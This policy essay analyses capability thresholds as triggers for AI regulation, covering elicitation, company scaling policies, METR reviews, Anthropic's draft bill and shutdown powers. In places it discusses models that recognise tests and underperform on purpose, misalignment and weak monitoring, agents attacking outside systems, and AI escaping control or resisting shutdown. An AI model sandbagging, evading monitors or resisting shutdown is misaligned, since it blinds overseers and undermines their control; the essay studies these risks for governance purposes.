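All the tests of finished models measure what a model did, which may be less than what it could have done. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, for instance with better instructions, more tools, more time or some extra training. A tester who does this badly gets a low score from a capable model. Unequal elicitation can also distort comparisons. On Anthropic's index, Claude models ran in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the public one, so the true gap between the companies may be smaller than the gap in their scores.

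Outside testers have more reason than the company to draw out a model's full capabilities, but they often have less access and less time. Users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model for months after the official test.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave more carefully than in ordinary use or perform below its ability, and either would make the result misleadingly reassuring. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. Of the four measures, pretraining loss is probably the least vulnerable to this problem, because it is measured on a model that only predicts text and has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Tests of behaviour, such as Anthropic's misalignment scores, are the most vulnerable.

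Both problems give a regulator further reason to trust a high score more than a low one.

### How large a safety margin should be

If tests understate a model's ability, the trigger takes effect late. Suppose the true time horizon is u times the measured one and the horizon doubles every D months. The delay is

D × log₂(u) months.

Suppose models' time horizon, the length of task they can manage, doubles every four months. If tests measure only half the true horizon, a duty meant to start at 40 hours will start four months late, when models can manage 80-hour tasks. If tests measure only a quarter, it will start eight months late.

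Legislators can correct for this by dividing the threshold by u, so that the duty starts at a measured 20 hours. They also need the buffer described earlier, which leaves time to build safeguards, and an allowance for the gap between tests, since a model can cross the line the day after its last test. If danger begins at H hours, safeguards take L months and tests happen every I months, the duty should start at a measured horizon of

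H ÷ (u × 2^((L + I) ÷ D)).

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4 months. If safeguards take 12 months to put in place, tests run every 3 months, and the uncertainty factor u is 2, the duty would have to begin at about 1.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* put the best model at about five hours by early 2026, so a trigger with this much margin would already apply.

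A margin that is too large is also costly. If the tests were accurate and the horizon doubled only once a year, the duty would start 57 months before the danger, when 15 months would have been enough. Better measurement has direct economic value because it lets the duty start later. In the fast case, cutting u from 2 to 1.2 and testing every month would raise the starting point from 1.5 hours to 3.5, which the horizon would reach almost five months later.

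Testers could estimate u by retesting a year-old model with everything people have since learned about using it, then comparing the result with its score at release. If the best later attempt raised the measured horizon by 30%, a margin of 1.3 would cover that part of the error. The method would miss abilities that nobody has yet drawn out, and it would reveal little about models that hold back on purpose.

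### Which measures could carry a legal duty

Pretraining loss is good enough to trigger a duty to notify the government and start testing. The law could compare each new model's loss on a secret text with that of the same company's previous best model, which avoids most of the problems of comparing models across companies. A mistaken trigger would do little harm. Regulators should not use loss alone to decide whether a company may continue training, because it misses capability gained after pretraining, as in models like o3.

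A capability index could support somewhat stronger duties, such as giving outside testers access or observing a waiting period. For the waiting period Amodei proposes, a fixed gain on a public index would be a clearer trigger than an official's impression of how much a model has improved. The law should specify the version of the index, the testing set-up and which end of the confidence interval counts. Time horizons could serve the same purpose once testers have timed people on enough long tasks, but their confidence intervals are currently too wide.

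Safeguards against a particular danger should depend on tests for that danger. A model that clearly helps novices through the hard steps of making a weapon should trigger those safeguards, regardless of its loss or index score. A negative result alone should never end the inquiry, and the developer should have to explain why the test would have found the ability if the model had it.

The case for stricter uses depends on evidence that companies and governments could collect within a year. Two teams could test the same models independently. Courts could reasonably rely on the measure if the teams almost always agreed on which models had crossed a threshold. If they often disagreed, the threshold should trigger only further testing. A third party could also score several companies' models on the same secret text and check how well loss per character predicts the ability of the finished models.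 A close match among models trained since early 2026 would strengthen Pachocki's case for a shared limit, while more pairs like GPT-4o and o3 would confirm Kaplan's objection.

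## What companies did when their own thresholds were reached

The only capability triggers with a record of use are those AI companies wrote for themselves. According to the UK government's announcement, the companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted 20 signatories but only 12 published policies, so at least eight companies were ten months late.

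All 12 policies in METR's comparison cover safeguards on deployment, and 11 cover the security of model weights. But nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although each company had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

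### Anthropic's weapons safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, although it had not confirmed that the model did.

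Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained the third version of its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. A negative result goes out of date when a better model arrives, whereas a clearly positive one would have stayed useful because a newer model is unlikely to be much worse at the same task.

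The main safeguards were classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also gave some trusted users exemptions, paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and tightened security for the model's weights. It had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, and the safeguards were in place when the model came out.

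Eight days before the release, though, Anthropic narrowed the security standard, which had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its record of changes, Anthropic said the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. Only Anthropic knows whether its security would have met the old standard by the release.

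The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and raised its assessment of the weapons risk. Even a small gap can matter if safeguards must turn away 999 of every 1,000 people seeking help with a weapon, as in the earlier example. If classifiers achieve that on 98% of traffic but miss the other 2% entirely, about 21 people in 1,000 get help, 21 times the limit. People who looked for the gap would succeed more often. A regulator would therefore have to keep checking safeguards long after a trigger had brought them into force.

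### OpenAI's first "High" ratings

OpenAI's policy has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

OpenAI anticipated reaching its High threshold for biology. According to METR, it rated o1-preview as medium risk because the model could help experts plan, and later judged that a version of deep research without safeguards was "on the cusp" of helping novices. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can complete tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High and described the decision as a precaution. The safeguards took effect at release and included training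 the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use at all times.

OpenAI first gave a High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026, to a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The High threshold covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important software flaws automatically. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack. It added automated monitoring and limited some advanced uses to vetted customers.

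Both companies added safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that not knowing whether its own model was dangerous weakened its case.

### The strongest models of 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, was the first model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the safety decisions that were very costly to Anthropic. Yet none of the four capability thresholds in the company's policy that spring concerned hacking, so if hacking was the reason for the delay, no threshold triggered it.

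Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, links these slowdowns to a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved, but doesn't mention a published threshold.

Anthropic had thresholds for automating AI research, but they proved hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one when it released the previous model.

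Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the junior-researcher threshold. A new category for sabotage served part of the same purpose. The remaining threshold for AI research was much higher. To reach it, a model would have to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. If doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research labour, as in one of the earlier examples, researchers could become three times as productive without crossing the threshold. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but a reader who had thought the threshold referred to productivity would have expected safeguards much sooner.

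By August, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied a research threshold that the company had updated again since February. Anthropic concluded that Model 2 had not crossed it, but with less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy. On 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A duty triggered by METR's judgment would have started 16 weeks after 15 July.

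### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

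The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. In place of the old promise, the policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. A later revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

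Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, politicians had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models. For example, RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

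The difficulty of the safeguards explains why Anthropic would not promise to have them ready, but not why it gave up the promise to pause. A developer that cannot protect a model can choose not to train it. Anthropic defends that decision by arguing that if a careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023. The main changes since then were that the higher thresholds were closer and government help looked less likely.

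In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite argued that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it could not drop them. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that Anthropic staff had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, and that this was very different from pausing only if everyone else does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The critic seems right that this was a massive change. If the pause had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could easily have said so in the original policy.

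Anthropic had also adjusted its rules before. In 2024 it admitted it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of other tests. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger, because Anthropic had decided the level of ability it originally chose did not justify ASL-3.

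Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In total, the company revised the policy seven times in 32 months.

California's SB 53 does not prevent such revisions, and Anthropic complies with it through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, calls that framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic was using Model 2 internally. Amodei defends both the framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

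### What happens when a rival is less careful

The new policy still contains promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
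| Strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay until it does |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Amodei has said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. The rivals are also unlikely to all be careful. If each of four rivals independently had a 70% chance of having adequate protections, all four would have them only 24% of the time.

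In a race like that, Anthropic may justify going ahead by using a marginal risk analysis, which considers how much risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the company has to publish a comparison with its competitors, and both its board and the trust have to approve the risk report.

Companies that measure only marginal risk, the risk a model adds when other models are already available, can miss a danger they create together. Suppose criminals have a 4% chance of causing a disaster without AI, and a 6% chance if they can use either of two equally capable models. Withdrawing one model would leave the chance at 6%, because the criminals could use the other. Each company can therefore correctly report that its marginal risk is zero, although the two models together add two percentage points.

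OpenAI has a similar clause. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Letting a rival's release affect OpenAI's safeguards seems at odds with how OpenAI defines its biology threshold. That threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model doesn't affect whether OpenAI's model reaches it.

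### METR's review of the low-risk claim

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE attributes the increase to that summer's cybersecurity incidents. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

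They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

As models improve, Anthropic would have to rely on its other arguments, some of which are modest. For example, the company claimed only that its protections were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected all its behaviour.

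The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not investigate the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's feedback led only to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. METR had been harsher about an earlier report, finding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

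### Did the triggers work?

Supporters of voluntary triggers can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI added real safeguards on time and without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic says its policy forced it to develop better filters, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safeguards may become more ad hoc.

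Critics can reply that these safeguards were affordable, since Anthropic itself says it could introduce ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. When it expected the next level to be far more expensive, or to require a pause, it rewrote the policy before any model reached that level. A company that did only what it already thought worthwhile would have acted in much the same way.

The critics have the better case on pauses, since no company is known to have stopped development because a model crossed a published threshold. The supporters are probably right that a threshold helps get affordable safeguards in place, because it gives staff a deadline that managers have already accepted. The delay of Mythos and the slower training complicate both views, because they suggest that companies will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, but only when they choose to.

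Comparing companies with and without capability thresholds would show how much the thresholds contributed. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The thresholds made little difference if companies without them added similar biology filters once their models reached the same level, but they probably mattered if those companies released the models without filters.

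The threshold for automating AI research will be a harder test, because the safeguards Anthropic recommends at that level are expensive. If Anthropic confirms Cotra's conclusion that it has apparently crossed this threshold, and accepts a long delay while a rival continues development, voluntary triggers will look much stronger than they do now. If it raises the threshold again, legislators should assume that companies will move any threshold they control once it requires expensive safeguards or a long delay.

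Companies could make the test fairer by announcing, before they train a model, which version of their policy will apply to it. They could still correct a badly chosen threshold, but the correction would apply only to later models. They would also need to publish more detail. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. For the weapons safeguards, useful figures would include the share of traffic the filters cover and how quickly the company finds a gap. Outsiders could then compare these figures with what the policy promised.

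## Who may order a stop, and on what grounds

A company that writes its own thresholds also decides what happens when a model crosses one. A law can take that decision away from the company by making restrictions automatic, letting an official impose them, or having the government ask a court for an order. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) note that half of American adults want AI development paused. But they warn that lawmakers who propose "kill switches" (ways to shut an AI system down quickly) have not made clear who would use them, what they would turn off, and what would justify their use.

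### From test result to restriction

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains emergency shutdowns using the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. A law could treat AI the same way, for example by barring a developer from releasing any model that helps novices with weapons beyond a stated level until safeguards are in place. The restriction would apply the same day the tester reports that a model exceeds that level, so any delay would come earlier, while the model waits for its test.

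The weakness of the automatic design is that every testing error either stops a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through. Suppose testers examine 40 models a year, 2 of which are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, the rule would stop 1.6 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones a year, so more than half of its stops would be mistakes. Companies would also lobby over who runs the tests and where the threshold is set, because nothing after those decisions would be open to argument.

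An official with discretion can act without a test result and can consider information a test leaves out, such as intelligence about a planned attack. The US government's export controls on Anthropic show how quickly officials can act, but the company had no hearing first. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

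Political pressure is also hardest to rule out here. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that when Anthropic published its proposals for federal law that June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting. A company in that position cannot easily tell a safety order from a punishment. An official could just as easily spare a company with friends in government from such an order.

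If the government must persuade a judge before stopping a model, an angry official cannot stop one alone. Going to a judge takes longer, and it doesn't protect against pressure not to order a stop, because a judge cannot rule on a case that the government chooses not to bring.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

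| Step | Who acts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic assessment of the company and its models | An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | The company can pay the evaluator, though not according to the result |
| Report of an imminent risk within 72 hours | The evaluator | The evaluator may judge a serious risk not to be imminent |
| Petition to a federal court in Washington | The Commerce Department, which must make its own detailed case | Officials may lack the expertise, or decide not to file |
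| Decision on whether to suspend the model | A judge, who decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator | The judge may know little about AI |

*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) points out that the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the end of the assessment, not from when the threat appears. If evaluators start an assessment every 90 days, a dangerous capability that emerges at a random moment will exist for 45 days on average before the next one starts. If the assessment then takes 14 days, the report 3 (the only step with a deadline), the petition 10 and the ruling 7, the suspension comes an average of 79 days after the capability emerges.

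Critics objected to nearly every step. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that without such standards, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

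The thresholds are also so high that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met them, according to 陈 (2026) in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*. High thresholds may be appropriate, since a power to stop a catastrophe should rarely apply to smaller accidents, but the government would probably have no practice on lesser cases when it first used the power.

The draft would reportedly bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. These statements are hard to reconcile in a case like the one in June, when export controls had the effect of a suspension. If the bill did bar such orders and the Commerce Secretary declined to go to court, the federal government could have no other way to suspend a dangerous model.

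### What Amodei conceded

In June, Anthropic said that Congress should override state AI laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and that any override should be "surgical". The October draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Hashim, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said this would probably have made it harder to get a court order against a frontier developer than under existing law.

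Congress would also have had to pass another law to make the rules stricter, because the draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That is a serious flaw in a law about a technology that changes so quickly.

Within days, Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the language on state law to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. On 7 December, Amodei conceded that the language had been too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei had not read the document and that he said the staff who wrote it had gone beyond their task. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

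The concession did not cover the imminence test or the role of the court. Cimino had said of those only that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed, and that it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

### Imminent harm and dangerous ability

Anthropic defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by pointing out that they come from California's SB 53. But that law mostly uses its definition of catastrophic risk to decide what developers must plan for and report, while the draft used the same figures to decide when the government may stop a model. The draft also required the risk to be imminent. The Advanced AI Framework on which the draft was based (Anthropic, 2026) followed California in defining a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which includes risks that are not imminent.

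Unlike a capability threshold, an imminence test depends on what is about to happen. Suppose a developer is about to release, with weak safeguards, a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. A judge could reasonably find that no harm is imminent, even though the model has crossed the capability threshold.

Suppose a criminal group with stolen passwords is using an older model to run a large attack on hospitals, which will probably kill more than 50 people this week. The model has failed every test of dangerous hacking ability. The harm is imminent, but a rule based only on capability would not apply because the model is far below the capability threshold.

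The earlier example of weapons advice shows that the imminence test can miss a serious risk. If ten people a year try to make a biological weapon and an unprotected model raises each one's chance of success by ten percentage points, the model adds an average of one attack a year. The chance of at least one extra attack is then about 8% in the next 30 days and 95% over three years. On any given day, the government would struggle to show that an attack was imminent, even though one was very likely within three years.

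A judge might read "imminent risk" more loosely and find that the risk begins on the day of release, even if an attack is years away. The draft would then work much more like a capability trigger. Nobody would know which reading applied until a court ruled, perhaps during an emergency.

### Vague standards and wrongful shutdowns

Capability thresholds can also be vague, and a company should be able to tell in advance what would cause a shutdown. A law can make a capability threshold clear by naming the test, the set-up and the passing score. A test for imminence is much harder to write, because the result depends on the plans of people unknown to both the developer and the judge.

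Martin and Kelly (2026) offer a different basis for enforcement in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the law and policy site *Just Security*. They argue that governments can set constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI that companies can report on and outsiders can verify and independently audit. If the law required a filter on all of a model's traffic, for instance, a judge could order a stop because 2% of the traffic had no filter. The judge would decide whether the company had broken a rule, which courts do every day, rather than predict a catastrophe. Courts could issue orders faster, and the orders would be easier to challenge on the facts. But this approach works only for dangers that legislators anticipated well enough to write the constraint.

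Due process can allow a restriction to take effect before a hearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, through a formal mechanism that the company could quickly challenge in court. Cimino had compared Anthropic's proposal to emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replies that under those powers a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

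The case for stopping first depends on the size of the possible disaster. Let p be the chance that the model causes a disaster while the court is deciding, H the damage it would do and C the cost of a shutdown for the same period. If a shutdown would prevent the disaster, it is worth ordering one immediately when

p × H > C.

Suppose a shutdown costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day and the case takes 14 days, for a total of $700 million. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the government should wait for the hearing unless the chance of disaster is above 70%. If it would cost $100 billion, a 0.7% chance is enough to justify a shutdown before the hearing. A single standard of imminence will be too strict for the larger disaster or too lax for the smaller one.

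Anthropic's draft told the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public (C above). Calvin objected that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running (H). The judge would have found a risk above the draft's thresholds before weighing C, and so would have considered H to some extent. But the thresholds only set a minimum, and the draft did not require the judge to treat a possible pandemic differently from a billion-dollar cyberattack.

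Wrongful shutdowns harm people outside the company too. A hospital or power company that relies on a model would need a replacement within hours. Government compensation for mistaken orders would protect developers and customers, and might make judges more willing to grant urgent orders. But it could make officials too cautious if the money came from their agency's budget.

### Carrying out the order

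A valid order still has to reach someone who can turn the system off. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that this may be the developer, the owner of the chips or a network operator, depending on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, its developer can cut off that user without affecting others. If an agent has escaped its developer's systems, several companies may have to act together, and stopping it may cause more disruption. Officials therefore need to know where the problem is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least damage, who can carry it out and how to check that it worked.

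Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might also fail to find the hardware, and backup generators might keep it running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

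Some lawmakers want to require companies to build shutdown mechanisms in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu helped introduce, is based on the concern that AI systems can resist human intervention. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose such mandates in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). One danger is that a hacker could break into a switch meant for officials and use it. That is a good reason to require several people to approve a shutdown, and to prefer switches that affect one model or one customer over those that affect a whole data centre.

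Governments cannot shut down every copy of a model whose weights are already public. Suppose 50,000 people download a model before a court orders its withdrawal. Even if websites delete it, cloud companies refuse to run it, and these measures disable 99% of the copies, 500 remain on private machines. Governments then have to rely on other measures, such as screening purchases of biological materials.

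The imminence test works particularly badly for models with public weights. Before publication, an attack may be years away, so the government cannot meet the test. By the time an attack is imminent, the weights are already public and an order against the developer is useless. For these models, the restriction has to apply before release and depend on capability. It would also have to cover smaller developers. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. An American order would still not stop a foreign company from publishing its weights.

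### What an automatic rule gains and loses

An automatic rule treats companies the same whether or not the government likes them. It is also faster than waiting for an official to decide, and it spares officials from making unpopular decisions about valuable products on uncertain evidence. These are large advantages when a mistake cannot be undone, as when a model's weights have been made public.

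A fixed rule would require a stop even on a false alarm, and it would not cover a danger that nobody had listed. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when Mythos Preview arrived, and a statute written at the same time might well have had the same gap, whereas an official with the power to order a stop could have acted anyway.

A second test would help with the false alarms. In the example of 40 models a year, suppose the first positive result triggers a short automatic hold, and a separate team then repeats the test with the same accuracy. If the tests' errors are independent, the second test confirms about 1.4 of the 3.5 holds a year, nearly all of them for dangerous models. The other 2.1 are disputed, and about one in seven of those involves a dangerous model that the second test missed. A judge could properly hear two disputed cases a year, with each model still on hold and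 a deadline for the decision.

Officials should keep a separate power to seek an urgent court order for dangers outside the listed thresholds, and an imminence test makes sense for those orders. Because there is no agreed test for such dangers, the government should have to show that it cannot wait for one. Anthropic's draft allowed a stop only under that exceptional standard. Legislators could safely make the automatic holds last longer if retests almost always confirmed the first result, but should keep them short if retests overturned most of them, as in this example.

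## What the United States has built

As of December 2026, no federal law required an AI company to let the government test a model before releasing it. Federal officials still knew a good deal about unreleased models, mostly because companies had chosen to tell them. Three states had passed binding laws on frontier AI, but only California's was in force.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

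The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI systems. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It would be the natural body to run the tests for a federal capability trigger, but for now it depends on companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release.

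The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If a full set of tests cost $500,000, the invented price used earlier, the whole budget would cover 20 models a year.

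The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope the connection will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. That concern would be more serious under a capability trigger, because a test result could then keep a valuable product off the market. Publishing the results, or at least letting a second team repeat the tests, would make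 interference easier to spot.

In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, and a weapons threshold would need tests of this kind.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate would make the centre harder for an administration to close or reorganise, but would not by itself oblige companies to hand over their models.

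### Voluntary review before release

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that partly revives this oversight. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, it sets up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release and a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information.

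Officials finished the details by early August. Goryachev, a blogger, lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants and says that testing can take place up to 30 days before public release. He adds that the companies helped set the threshold for which models are covered.

A review tied to release misses whatever a company does with a model beforehand. Suppose a developer uses a new model in its own research for four months before releasing it. If government testers get the model 30 days before release, they first see it after three months of use. Anthropic's staff heavily used Model 2 while it was unreleased, and the agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 mostly did so during tests. A mandatory review would have the same gap unless it started when internal use did.

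### The National Security Agency's hidden role

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government secrets, may already do more to restrain frontier AI than any civilian agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or the legal power involved.

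On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

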